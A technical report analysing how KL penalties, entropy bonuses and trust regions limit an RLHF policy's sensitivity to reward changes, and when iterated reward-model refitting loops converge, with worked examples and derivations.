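# KL penalties, entropy bonuses and trust regions as bounds on how strongly a policy responds to reward changes

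## Refitting loops and what a sensitivity bound is

KL penalties, entropy bonuses and trust regions are methods in reinforcement learning (the training of a system by reward) that keep the system's behaviour from changing too much or too quickly. Developers of language models use all three. They also often train in a loop, in which they train the model against a learned score, collect its new outputs, relearn the score from those outputs, and repeat. The known theorems guarantee that this loop settles, but only when a small change in the score causes little change in the model's behaviour. This report examines whether the three methods ensure this, how strongly, and with what drawbacks.

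A policy is the probability distribution over outputs that a model produces for a given input. For a language model, the input is a prompt and the outputs are all the answers it might write. A reward model is a learned function that scores outputs as a proxy for what people want. Usually annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit the reward model so that its scores predict their choices. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between two scores matters, and an answer that scores one point higher than the other wins about 73% of comparisons.

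According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a reward model fitted only once gives unreliable scores when training pushes the policy into the high-reward region, because the model learned from the initial policy's outputs, which mostly earn low rewards. The paper also describes the usual remedy, a refitting loop in which the updated policy writes new outputs, people label them, and developers refit the reward model on the labels and train the policy again.

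Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the loop for four rounds on a policy of 410 million parameters, with a reward model of 7 billion parameters standing in for the human annotators. The gap between the learned reward and the annotators' reward narrowed from round to round, and the gains tailed off after the third. Some overoptimisation (a policy that scores well on the learned reward while the annotators' reward stalls or falls) remained after the fourth. The loop seems to have been settling, but four rounds of reward curves aren't enough to establish that the reward model would have stopped changing.

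### Distances between policies

The running example is a single prompt with two possible answers, A and B. A KL penalty measures how far a policy has moved from a reference policy, which is usually the model before reinforcement learning. Here the reference policy gives each answer probability ½.

The KL divergence between two distributions is the log of the first's probability divided by the second's, averaged over outcomes drawn from the first. It is measured here in nats (units of the natural logarithm). Suppose the reference answers A 50% of the time and training produces a policy that answers A 90% of the time. The trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5), about 0.37 nats. A policy that always answers A reaches the maximum in this example, ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. KL divergence depends on the order of the distributions, so putting the reference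 first gives 0.51 nats for the 90% policy instead of 0.37.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 90% policy is 0.4 from the reference, and "always A" and "always B" are 1 apart.

A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if a change of size s in its input never changes its output by more than L times s. Tripling a number, for example, has constant 3. The square root is continuous but has no finite constant near zero. Moving its input from 0 to 0.0001 moves its output by 0.01, which is a hundred times as much, and the ratio grows without limit closer to zero. Continuity alone therefore doesn't limit how strongly a function responds to small changes in its input. A policy's sensitivity constant is the smallest valid L for the map from rewards to policies, and its value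 depends on how one measures changes in each.

### The convergence theorem

The theorem comes from work on predictions that alter what they predict. If a bank expects a borrower to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and study what happens when the bank keeps retraining on the data that results from using its last model. The parameters of the deployed model are θ, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying it. Each round of retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θ). A model is performatively stable if it already has the lowest average loss on the data that its own deployment produces, so that retraining returns the same model.

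Three constants decide the matter.

- ε, the sensitivity, measures how far the data move per unit of change in the parameters. The distance between data distributions is the Wasserstein-1 or earth mover's distance: the least average distance over which one must carry probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- m, the strong convexity, measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. A large m pins the minimum in place.
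- ℓ, the smoothness, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.

If ε is below m/ℓ, retraining converges to a unique stable point wherever it starts. The argument compares two deployed models whose parameters are a distance s apart.

1. By sensitivity, the two data distributions lie at most εs apart.
2. By smoothness, the slope of the average loss at any fixed parameter setting then differs by at most ℓεs between the two datasets.
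3. Take the minimum for the second dataset, where the second slope is zero. The first slope there is at most ℓεs. By strong convexity the slope rises by at least m per unit of distance from a minimum, so the first minimum can be no further away than (εℓ/m)·s.

Every refit therefore multiplies distances by at most εℓ/m. When that factor is below 1 the iterates close in on a single point, by the Banach fixed-point theorem. The factor also sets the speed. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds cut the initial error a thousandfold; with 0.95 the same reduction can take 135 rounds, which is more refits of a reward model than anyone is likely to pay for. (With finite samples Perdomo and colleagues need the stricter condition ε < m/(2ℓ), and the loop then reaches a small neighbourhood of the stable point.)

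The threshold is tight, as a simple example shows. Let the model predict a single number θ under squared loss, for which m equals ℓ, and let the outcome after deployment always be 1 + εθ. The best refit after deploying θ is then 1 + εθ. With ε = 0.5 and a start at zero, retraining gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. With ε = 1 it gives 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no stable point exists. With ε = 2 a stable point exists at −1, but retraining moves away from it, giving 1, 3, 7, 15. The guarantee also needs strong convexity. For a loss that is convex but not strongly convex, Perdomo and colleagues construct a case in which retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is.

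Tightness means that no weaker condition on these constants covers every problem, but some loops above the threshold still converge. In a credit-scoring simulation by the same team, retraining settled within a few rounds for small values of ε, although only ε = 0.01 met the condition. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, derives a convergence rate for squared loss. If the deployed prediction feeds back into the outcome with strength b, and the refit carries a quadratic penalty of weight δ on the size of the predictions, then each round multiplies the distance to the fixed point by b/(1+δ). A large enough δ makes the loop converge however strong the feedback. The penalty also moves the fixed point. In the simplest version of the model, the fixed point keeps the direction of the signal that doesn't depend on deployment but changes its scale. So a developer can also stabilize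 a loop by regularizing the reward model's refit, leaving the policy as responsive as before.

Convergence also doesn't guarantee the best reward model. A stable reward model is the best fit to the outputs of the policy trained on it, but a different reward model might have a lower loss on the outputs of its own policy. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between a stable model and the one with the lowest such loss by a multiple of ε/m, so a small sensitivity also keeps these two models close together.

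### The theorem applied to the loop

In the refitting loop, as Wolf and colleagues explicitly state, developers refit the reward model, and the data are the policy's labelled outputs. A change in the reward model's parameters changes the rewards by at most K times as much. The change in rewards then shifts the policy, in total variation, by at most the sensitivity constant L times the change in rewards. This shift changes the data by at most its size times Δ, the largest distance between two data points. If the prompts stay the same and annotators judge a given output the same way each time, then ε is at most K·L·Δ, or twice that when each data point contains two sampled answers. K and Δ depend on the reward model and on how one measures the data, while L depends on the policy and could conceivably be controlled by a KL penalty, an entropy bonus or a trust region.

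The theorem fits the loop imperfectly in several ways. It assumes a loss that is convex in the parameters, but reward models are neural networks, whose losses are not. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) drops this assumption but needs a stronger one about sensitivity, so a limit on the policy's response matters there too. The theorem also assumes that the same reward model leads to the same data whenever it is deployed. That is roughly true if every round trains the policy afresh from the same starting model, but not if each round continues from the last round's policy, because the outputs then depend on history. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extends the convergence results to responses that depend on the current state as well as the deployed model. Finally, the basic theorem assumes refitting on only the newest data, whereas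 Wolf and colleagues got their best results by pooling the data from all rounds.

A change in the policy might not affect the refit at all, because it changes which outputs the annotators see but not necessarily how they judge any given output. Hardt proves that under squared loss, this kind of shift leaves the refit unchanged if the model can represent the right prediction for every input and every input keeps appearing in the data. Real reward models probably meet neither condition. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examines what happens when the first condition fails. If no setting of the parameters matches human judgment everywhere, the best available approximation depends on how the policy distributes probability over outputs, even with unlimited data.

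In the two-answer example, suppose that A and B both deserve a score of −0.05, but the reward model can only give them opposite scores, θ and −θ. Annotators score the policy's outputs correctly, and developers fit θ to those scores by least squares. If the policy answers A with probability p, the best fit is θ = 0.05·(1 − 2p), and the reward gap between A and B is 0.1·(1 − 2p). The refit gives a negative score to whichever answer the policy gives more often and a positive score to the other, though both deserve −0.05. A reward model with a separate score for each answer would return −0.05 for both after one round, as long as the policy still produced both.

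### The jump of a pure maximizer

A policy that simply maximizes reward always answers A if A scores higher by 0.001, and switches entirely to B if B scores higher by 0.001. A change of 0.002 in the reward gap therefore moves the policy by a total variation distance of 1, a ratio of 500. With gaps of one millionth, the ratio is 500,000. No finite L bounds this ratio for every gap, so the pure maximizer has no sensitivity constant.

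A policy that always answers A leads to a gap of −0.1, so the next policy always answers B. That policy leads to a gap of +0.1, so the one after it always answers A again, and the loop alternates indefinitely. Shrinking the rewards wouldn't help, because the policy depends only on the sign of the gap.

Suppose the policy instead gives A probability ½ + L·gap, cut off at 0 and 1. Near the tie, each round multiplies the gap by −0.2·L. With L = 2, a gap of 0.1 becomes −0.04, then 0.016, and the policy settles at probability ½. With L = 5, the gap flips between 0.1 and −0.1 without shrinking. With L above 5, even a tiny initial gap grows until the policy swings between the extremes. The theorem gives the same threshold, since ε is 4L, m is 2 and ℓ is 0.1, which makes εℓ/m equal to 0.2·L. The value of ℓ is how much the slope of the loss changes per unit of change in the data, which is the only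 part of smoothness that the proof uses.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that the same jump can occur in sequential decision problems in general, with any number of tied actions. Wherever several actions tie for best, arbitrarily small changes in the reward can make any one of them the only best action. If the policy had spread its probability evenly over k tied actions, it then moves by a total variation distance of (k − 1)/k. The optimal value of each action, however, changes by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest reward change, where γ is the discount factor, the weight on rewards one step later. A plot of the reward achieved in training could therefore stay almost flat while the policy changed completely.

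If A leads by a clear margin, a small change in the reward does not change the maximizer. The jump's practical importance therefore depends on how common near-ties are. Xu argues that they are common in language, where many different answers or chains of reasoning deserve about the same score.

Wolf and colleagues conclude that the theorem's guarantee does not hold for the loop as a whole. They write that the map from reward model to data is "generally not ε-sensitive", because small changes in the reward model can greatly change the optimal policy. They don't prove this, but it is true of a policy that only maximizes reward. Their own training objective, however, also subtracts a KL penalty with coefficient β = 0.0001. The exact optimum of a KL-penalized objective, known as the Gibbs policy, has a finite sensitivity constant, though with a coefficient this small the constant may be too large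 to be useful.

### Three bounds that are easy to confuse

People who say that a training method "keeps the policy from changing too much" may have any of three properties in mind.

The theorem requires a bound on how much the policy changes when the reward changes. If two rewards differ by s, the policies trained on them must differ by at most L·s, so that difference must shrink to zero as s does.

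A bound on the size of one update limits how far the policy can move from the previous policy. Suppose the maximizer can shift at most 0.05 of probability per update and starts at 50% A. It moves to 55% A if A has a slightly higher reward, and to 45% A if B does. The two resulting policies are 0.1 apart after one update and 1 apart, the maximum, after ten, even though the two rewards are nearly identical. In the refitting loop above, with one update per round and a start at 52% A, the limit makes the oscillation small but doesn't stop it, and the policy alternates between 52% and 47% A forever.

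A bound on total distance from the reference limits where the policy can end up. If the reference chooses A 50% of the time and the maximizer must stay within 0.2 of it in total variation, the maximizer will choose A 70% of the time when A has the higher reward and 30% of the time when A has the lower reward. The probability of A still jumps whenever the reward gap changes sign, but by 0.4 instead of 1.

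The response bound also doesn't imply the other two bounds. The policy with L = 2 changes gradually as the reward changes, but a gap of 0.25 is enough to move it to "always A", which is as far from the reference as this example allows. If the gap then changes to −0.25, a single retraining moves the policy to "always B".

In practice, too, a policy can stay within a limit on each round and still end up far from the original model. Wolf and colleagues tried starting each round's policy from the previous round's policy, or from a blend of that policy and its starting point, instead of from the original model. KL divergence from the original model then compounded over the rounds, so later rounds started far from it. Policies that had overoptimised early mostly failed to recover, and restarting from the original model every round was the most robust option.

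The same caution applies to KL figures in a training log, since they measure distance from the reference policy rather than sensitivity to reward changes. In the capped example, the policy stays within 0.08 nats of the reference, but in the refitting loop it flips between 70% A and 30% A every round.

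## The exact bound from a KL penalty toward a fixed reference

A KL penalty with a fixed coefficient β gives the kind of bound that the convergence theorem requires, with a sensitivity constant of 1/(4β). Here the size of a reward change is its span, the largest change over all outputs minus the smallest. The constant is derived by finding the optimal policy under the penalty and comparing the optimal policies for two different rewards.

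### The Gibbs policy

Fix a prompt and treat each whole answer as a single choice. Let q(a) be the reference policy's probability of answer a, and r(a) the reward of that answer. Under a KL penalty, the value of a policy μ is

(expected reward under μ) − β·KL(μ‖q),

so each nat of divergence from the reference costs β units of reward. The policy with the highest value is

π(a) = q(a)·exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

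where Z is the sum of q(a)·exp(r(a)/β) over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Gibbs policy. It takes its name from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probabilities of a system's states at a fixed temperature.

To see why no other policy does better, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(a) = β·ln(π(a)/q(a)) + β·ln Z, and substitute this into the value of μ. The terms that contain q cancel, and the value becomes

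β·ln Z − β·KL(μ‖π).

The first part doesn't depend on μ. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π is the only optimum. Any other policy μ falls short of it by exactly β·KL(μ‖π). *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this identity, which it calls the Gibbs variational principle. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove a more general version for multi-step decisions in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For a wide class of penalties, the optimum is unique and any other policy's shortfall equals a divergence that the penalty defines.

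With two answers, A and B, and a 50/50 reference, the Gibbs policy answers A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−gap/β)), where the gap is r(A) − r(B). A gap of 0.1 gives 73% A at β = 0.1, 88% at β = 0.05 and more than 99.99% at β = 0.01. Near a tie, the policy changes gradually. At β = 0.1, moving the gap from −0.001 to 0.001 raises the probability of A from 49.75% to 50.25%, while a pure maximizer would switch from always answering B to always answering A.

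The rewards enter the formula only as r/β. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving β, and a coefficient of 0.1 on rewards between 0 and 1 is equivalent to a coefficient of 1 on rewards between 0 and 10. Adding the same constant to every reward has no effect, because it multiplies Z and each term by the same factor.

### From a change in reward to a change in policy

Suppose the reward of each answer changes by u(a), and the span of u is s. Dividing the new Gibbs policy π′ by the old one gives

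π′(a)/π(a) = exp(u(a)/β)·Z/Z′.

The reference has dropped out. The rest of the argument uses only these ratios.

1. The factor Z/Z′ is the same for every answer, so the largest ratio is exp(s/β) times the smallest.
2. Take any set of answers, with probability p under the old policy and p′ under the new one. The quotient p′/p is a weighted average of the ratios inside the set, so it is at most the largest ratio. Likewise (1 − p′)/(1 − p) is at least the smallest. The odds of the set, p/(1 − p), therefore grow by a factor of at most exp(s/β), and their logarithm grows by at most s/β.
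3. A given rise in log-odds moves the probability furthest when it is centred on 50%, going from −s/(2β) to +s/(2β). The probability then rises by tanh(s/(4β)).

The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is nearly equal to its argument when the argument is small and levels off at 1 when it is large. Since the argument covers every set of answers, and falls in probability as well as rises, it bounds the total variation distance:

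TV(π, π′) ≤ tanh(s/(4β)) ≤ s/(4β) ≤ (largest absolute change)/(2β).

The last step holds because a span is at most twice the largest absolute change, with equality when the largest gain equals the largest loss.

Two answers are enough to attain the first bound. If the reference is 50/50, and B's reward is s/2 higher than A's before the change and s/2 lower after it, the probability of A rises by exactly tanh(s/(4β)). A lopsided reference doesn't tighten the bound in general, because some initial reward gap will offset the imbalance. For small s, tanh(s/(4β)) is close to s/(4β), so 1/(4β) is the smallest coefficient of s in a linear bound that holds for all rewards.

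| Span of the reward change | β | Largest possible shift, tanh(s/(4β)) | Linear bound, s/(4β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 250 |

The last row holds for any two policies, since total variation distance cannot exceed 1. So a KL penalty always gives a finite sensitivity constant, but the constant restricts the policy only if β is not much smaller than the reward changes that occur. Wolf and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.0001, which allows a reward change of span 0.001 to shift the policy by 0.99 in total variation distance.

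The same formula also limits the distance from the reference. The reference is itself the Gibbs policy for a constant reward, so if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the trained policy is within tanh(1/(4β)) of it. At β = 0.1 this limit is 0.99, which is again almost no restriction. The ratios of individual probabilities are more informative. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) notes that with rewards in this range, no answer's probability changes by more than a factor of exp(1/β) from the reference. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, so an answer that the reference gives once in a million samples can reach a probability of at most 2.2%.

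### Published versions of the bound

*Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* (Cohen and Fausti, 2023) proves this bound in terms of the Hilbert metric, a distance between distributions that equals the span of the difference between their log-probabilities. For two Gibbs policies with the same β and reference, this distance is exactly s/β. Total variation is at most the hyperbolic tangent of a quarter of the distance, for both finite and infinite sets of outcomes, and some pairs of distributions attain the bound. An earlier inequality by Atar and Zeitouni, which the paper improves on, would give 0.91·s/β here, between three and four times the linear bound above.

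*Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) proves the linear bound for policies trained with an entropy bonus, using a temperature in place of β. The result carries over to a KL penalty toward any reference q that gives every answer some probability. Adding β·ln q(a) to the reward turns the entropy bonus into that penalty, and the added term cancels in the difference between two rewards. The paper's constant is 1/2 instead of 1/4 because it sums the absolute differences in probability, which gives twice the total variation distance. Xu also proves that an entropy bonus removes the jumps that occur when a policy only maximizes reward.

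The constant does not depend on the number of possible answers. Akbaş and colleagues compare their bound with an earlier one for general penalties, which grows with the square root of the number of actions. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10^500 different answers of 100 tokens, and a factor of the square root of that number would make any bound on its policy useless.

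### Typical responses and the worst case

The tanh bound assumes the most damaging reward change of a given span and the most exposed starting policy. For small changes an exact formula covers every other case. Let the reward be r + t·u and increase t from zero. The logarithm of each answer's probability then changes at the rate (u(a) − ū)/β, where ū is the average of u under the current policy. Let f be any quantity that varies from answer to answer, such as length. Multiplying the rate by f(a) and averaging over the policy gives

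rate of change of the average of f = Cov(f, u)/β,

with the covariance taken under the current policy. In Akbaş and colleagues the same fact appears in matrix form: the derivatives of the softmax probabilities with respect to the rewards are the covariance matrix of the policy's choice, divided by the temperature.

For example, suppose a refit adds 0.001 to the reward for every word, and a policy's answer lengths have a standard deviation of 50 words. The covariance between length and the reward change is 0.001 × 2,500, or 2.5. At β = 0.1, the formula predicts that the average answer grows by about 25 words.

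To recover the bound on probabilities, let f be 1 on some set of answers and 0 elsewhere. If the set has probability p, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the average reward change inside the set and the average outside it. That difference is at most s, and p(1 − p) is at most ¼, so the set's probability changes at a rate of at most s/(4β), as before.

A policy that almost always gives one kind of answer responds much less than this. If the set has a probability of 99%, p(1 − p) is 0.0099, about 1/25 of its maximum. The response is also weak when the reward change has little to do with the set, since the two averages are then almost equal.

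A large span may also come from a few outputs that the policy rarely produces. Suppose a refit raises the reward by 0.1 for outputs that make up 0.1% of the total and leaves the rest unchanged. At β = 0.1, the worst-case shift for this span is 0.245, but the actual shift is only 0.0017, because those outputs rise to just 0.27% of the total.

A bound can account for such cases by using the variance of the reward change instead of its span. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* proves that the KL divergence between two Gibbs policies is at most φ(b)·Var(u)/β², where the variance is under the first policy, b is the furthest that u rises above its average in units of β, and φ(b) is (exp(b) − 1 − b)/b². For small changes, φ is close to ½. Pinsker's inequality states that total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so the shift is at most about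 (standard deviation of u)/(2β). In the example with one output in a thousand, the bound without this approximation is 0.019, much closer to the true value than 0.245. The standard deviation is at most half the span, so the approximate bound is never larger than s/(4β). The two are equal when half of the policy's probability receives the highest change and half the lowest.

A policy can still shift a lot when each single answer is rare. Cohen and Fausti give a sharper bound for cases where the starting distribution is known. With two answers at 99% and 1%, a change of span 0.1 at β = 0.1 can shift the policy by at most 0.017. But they also point out that the improvement can become negligible when there are many possible outcomes, since some set of outcomes is likely to have a total probability close to the worst value, which here is 38%. If a policy spreads its probability over thousands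 of phrasings, many sets of phrasings add up to about 38%, and a refit that raises the score of every answer in one of those sets by 0.1 shifts the policy by almost the full 0.245. Raising the score of every answer that contains a bulleted list could have this effect.

### The two-answer loop

The worst case is also what decides the stability of the two-answer loop, in which each refit lowers the score of whichever answer the policy gives more often. Let both answers now deserve −c/2 instead of −0.05. If the policy answers A with probability p, the refitted gap r(A) − r(B) is −c(2p − 1). The constant c measures the strength of the feedback, and it equals the size of the gap after a round in which the policy always gave the same answer. Developers then train the next policy from the same 50/50 reference, and its probability of A is

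1/(1 + exp(c(2p − 1)/β)).

At p = ½ the gap is zero and the policy stays where it is. If p rises above ½ by a small amount d, the gap falls by 2cd. By the covariance formula, the next policy's probability of A is then ¼ × 2cd/β = cd/(2β) below ½. The map from one round to the next therefore has slope −c/(2β) at the midpoint and is less steep everywhere else, because p(1 − p) is smaller there. If β exceeds c/2, each round brings any two policies closer together and the loop converges from every starting point. If β is below c/2, small departures from ½ grow.

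When c = 1, the threshold is β = 0.5. With β = 1 and a start at 90% A, the policy's share of A in successive rounds is 31%, 59%, 45%, 52% and 49%, and its distance from ½ soon halves each round. With β = 0.25 and a start at 52%, the share is 46%, 58%, 35%, 77% and 10%, and the policy ends up alternating between about 98% and 2%. The penalty keeps it only slightly away from the 100% and 0% that the pure maximizer reaches. The swing grows smoothly as β falls below the threshold. At β = 0.45, the policy alternates between 76% and 24%.

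The original example had c = 0.1, so its threshold is β = 0.05. At that coefficient the sensitivity constant 1/(4β) equals 5, the same value at which the simpler policy with probability ½ + L·gap began to alternate. The threshold also agrees with the convergence theorem. The earlier bound on the data's sensitivity was ε ≤ K·L·Δ, with K for the reward model and Δ for the data. With L = 1/(2β), the constant for the largest absolute change, the theorem's condition ε < m/ℓ becomes

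β > K·Δ·ℓ/(2m).

In the two-answer example, K = 1, Δ = 2, ℓ = c and m = 2, which gives c/2 again, so the general bound is tight in this case. For a real reward model, the right-hand side is very hard to estimate, so we can't use the formula to calculate a safe value of β. It does show that β needs to be larger when the reward model's scores are more sensitive to its parameters or when the loss has a flatter minimum.

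A loop with β below the threshold may still converge if the reference strongly prefers one answer. If c = 1 and β = 0.25 as before, but the reference answers A 99.5% of the time, the loop settles at about 89% A, where p(1 − p) is small enough to bring the slope below 1. With a reference that answers A 90% of the time, it doesn't settle. The 89% policy also differs from the one that a 50/50 reference and a larger β would produce. Both answers deserve the same score, but the policy gives A about eight times as often as B because the penalty holds it near its reference.

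### Contraction in games

The same problem arises in game theory. A player who always picks the best reply to an opponent can switch replies abruptly when the opponent's play barely changes, while a player whose choice probabilities follow the softmax formula (a quantal response) shifts gradually. With enough smoothing, repeated replies converge.

Nash learning from human feedback brings this idea to language models. Instead of using a reward model, it compares policies by the probability that a judge prefers one policy's answer to the other's. It can therefore represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no single score can. Under a KL penalty, the best reply to a fixed opponent is a Gibbs policy in which the reward of each answer is its probability of beating that opponent, so the tanh bound applies. If the opponent moves by a total variation distance d,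 each of these probabilities changes by at most d in either direction. The reward change then has a span of at most 2d, and the best reply moves by at most d/(2β). Repeated best replies are therefore guaranteed to converge if β exceeds ½.

Some games can converge with a smaller β than the general bound requires. In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference, the covariance formula shows that repeated best replies that start close to playing each move a third of the time spiral in toward that mix when β exceeds about 0.29, and spiral away from it when β is smaller.

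Nobody computes exact best replies for a large model. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) analyses a more realistic procedure, in which a parameterised policy takes gradient steps against itself. Its guarantee also requires a large enough β. The product of β and a constant for how steeply the objective slopes away from its optimum must be at least the square of a constant for how fast the policy changes with its parameters. Tiapkin and colleagues explain that this condition makes the best reply a strong enough contraction. They leave open whether the method needs the condition or only their proof does, since earlier work on the convex case does without it. In their experiments, however, training with a small β did not always improve the policy steadily.

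Mean-field games resemble the refitting loop even more closely. They model a very large population whose members each respond to the population's overall behaviour, which itself results from their responses, much as a reward model's training data result from the policy trained on that model. Akbaş and colleagues recount a finding by Cui and Koeppl that without smoothing, the map from one round's population to the next is either constant or not Lipschitz continuous. Akbaş and colleagues prove that the loop converges to a unique population distribution if the temperature exceeds an explicit threshold.

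The theorem also requires that the environment itself not react too strongly to the population, and no choice of temperature removes this requirement. The same is true for reward models, because a KL penalty weakens only the feedback that runs through the policy. If annotators saw the reward model's scores and adjusted their judgments in response, the data would still depend on the reward model even with an infinite β.

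According to Akbaş and colleagues, one result for games with a KL penalty toward a reference policy requires a stronger penalty the longer the game lasts. Yardim and colleagues note that guarantees of this type require heavy regularization, which biases the computed equilibrium. The policy that settled at 89% A is a small example of this bias.

### Premises

The bound of tanh(s/(4β)) rests on four premises.

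- The policy is the exact optimum of the penalized objective. If training stops short of the optimum by some amount of penalized reward, the identity for the Gibbs policy and Pinsker's inequality put the trained policy within √(shortfall/(2β)) of the optimum. With a shortfall of 0.001 and β = 0.1 this is 0.07, so two training runs on the same reward could end 0.14 apart. The allowance doesn't shrink with the reward change, and it grows as β falls. At β = 0.01 it is 0.45. With errors of this kind a loop that would otherwise converge can only be shown to reach a neighbourhood of the stable point.
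- The coefficient β is the same in both training runs. Changing β moves the policy even if the reward stays put, as in the two-answer example, where a gap of 0.1 gives 73% A at β = 0.1 and 88% at β = 0.05.
- The reference is the same in both runs. A new reference acts like a reward change of β times the logarithm of the new reference probability divided by the old one. At β = 0.1, moving the reference from 50% to 90% A has the same effect as raising the reward gap by 0.22. If each round takes the previous round's policy as its reference, these shifts can add up.
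- The reward change counts at its largest value, over every output that the reference could produce. Two reward models may agree to within 0.01 on every answer that annotators have seen and differ by 5 on an answer that nobody has sampled. The span is then at least 4.99, and at β = 0.1 the bound is practically 1.

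## Entropy bonuses as a KL penalty toward uniform behaviour

An entropy bonus is a KL penalty whose reference policy is the uniform distribution, so the bound on the Gibbs policy carries over with α in place of β. The entropy of a policy is the average of −ln π(a) over the answers that the policy gives. It is 0 if the policy always gives the same answer, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, if the policy gives each of n answers equally often. The KL divergence from the uniform distribution is the average of ln(π(a)/(1/n)), which equals ln n minus the entropy. Therefore

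α·entropy(π) = α·ln n − α·KL(π‖uniform).

The term α·ln n is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The optimum is the Gibbs policy with a constant reference, π(a) = exp(r(a)/α)/Z, and a reward change of span s moves it by at most tanh(s/(4α)). In the two-answer loop the reference was already 50/50, so the bonus and the penalty are the same objective. The loop converges if α exceeds c/2.

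Developers can also combine a KL penalty with an entropy bonus. *SAGE* (2026) derives the optimal policy for this case, which is proportional to q(a)^(β/(α+β))·exp(r(a)/(α+β)). Because the reward is divided by α + β, the sensitivity bound becomes tanh(s/(4(α+β))), and either coefficient can limit how strongly the policy responds to reward changes. The entropy bonus also moves the reference toward uniform. With α = β, a reference that answers A 90% of the time acts like one that answers A 75% of the time.

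The constant α·ln n matters, however, when the policy affects how many choices it makes. A language model picks one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and also decides when to stop. Over a whole answer, the entropy bonus exceeds the KL form by α·ln n per token, which favours longer answers. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) reports such an effect in Atari games, where a positive constant per step encourages longer episodes. The entropy version of its algorithm did slightly better than the standard algorithm and the KL version did worse, although the entropy and KL versions differ only by that constant.

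### Xu's theorem for sequences of decisions

In Proposition 4.7 of *The Policy Cliff*, Xu bounds the sensitivity of policies that make many decisions in a row. A state is the situation in which the policy chooses. For a language model it is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and an action is the next token. Q(x, a) is the value of taking action a in state x and then continuing optimally, with each later step discounted by a further factor of γ. At every step the policy collects α times its entropy in addition to the reward. The optimal values satisfy the soft Bellman equation

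Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ·E[α·ln Σ exp(Q(x′, a′)/α)],

where x′ is the next state and the sum runs over the actions a′ available there. The logarithm of the sum, multiplied by α, is a smoothed maximum: the most that any policy can obtain in x′ from average value plus α times entropy. For two actions that are each worth 1, it is 1.07 at α = 0.1.

Suppose that no reward changes by more than d.

1. The smoothed maximum never falls when a value rises, and adding a constant to all values adds the same constant to it. If no value changes by more than some amount, the smoothed maximum therefore doesn't either.
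2. The largest change in Q is then at most d plus γ times itself, which means at most d/(1−γ).
3. In each state the optimal policy is the softmax of Q/α, meaning exp(Q/α) scaled to add up to 1. Xu differentiates the softmax and finds that it moves by at most 1/(2α) in total variation per unit of the largest change in Q. The worst case is a set of actions with probability ½, as in the covariance argument for a single choice.
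4. Combining the last two steps, the policy in any state moves by at most d/(2α(1−γ)).

At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 the constant is 500, compared with 5 for a single choice at the same α. The bound therefore allows a reward change of 0.001 to shift the policy by up to 0.5, and a change of 0.002 or more to shift it by any amount. Shifts nearly as large as the bound can occur. Suppose a policy chooses once between A and B, then collects rewards forever without further choices. B's total is initially 0.1 higher, and the policy chooses A 27% of the time. If every reward after A rises by 0.001 and every reward after B falls by 0.001, the gap changes by 0.2 in A's favour, and the policy then chooses A 73% of the time.

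The proposition assumes that states and actions form compact spaces, transitions vary continuously, and γ is below 1. A finite vocabulary and a maximum answer length satisfy the first two conditions. Xu also allows several reward models that the policy weights differently in different states, but the weights must stay fixed when the rewards change. The result describes the exact optimum. Xu notes that it leaves out the noise of real training algorithms and that the paper doesn't test its predictions quantitatively.

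Only step 3 depends on the policy being smooth. Without the entropy bonus, the same bound holds for the values, but the policy jumps when actions tie for best. Xu proves this (Propositions 2.9 and 2.10) by raising the value of one tied action by a small amount e and solving the Bellman equation for the reward that would produce the new values. That reward differs from the original by at most (1+γ)·e, yet the raised action is now the only best one, however small e is. Rewards that only mark an answer as right or wrong make ties more common, because every route to a correct answer earns the same reward.

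Language-model training often uses no discounting. *EPO* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), for example, sets γ to 1 when training agents on tasks of more than 30 turns with a single reward at the end. The factor 1/(1−γ) is then infinite, and the proposition gives no bound. The single-choice argument still gives one for answers of limited length. The entropy of the distribution over whole answers is the expected sum of the entropies at each token, so without discounting the policy is choosing among whole answers with a bonus of α times the entropy of that distribution. The bound tanh(s/(4α)) then applies to whole answers. This is more useful than a bound per state, because a shift of 0.01 at each token can add up to a large shift over 300 tokens.

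### Entropy now and entropy later

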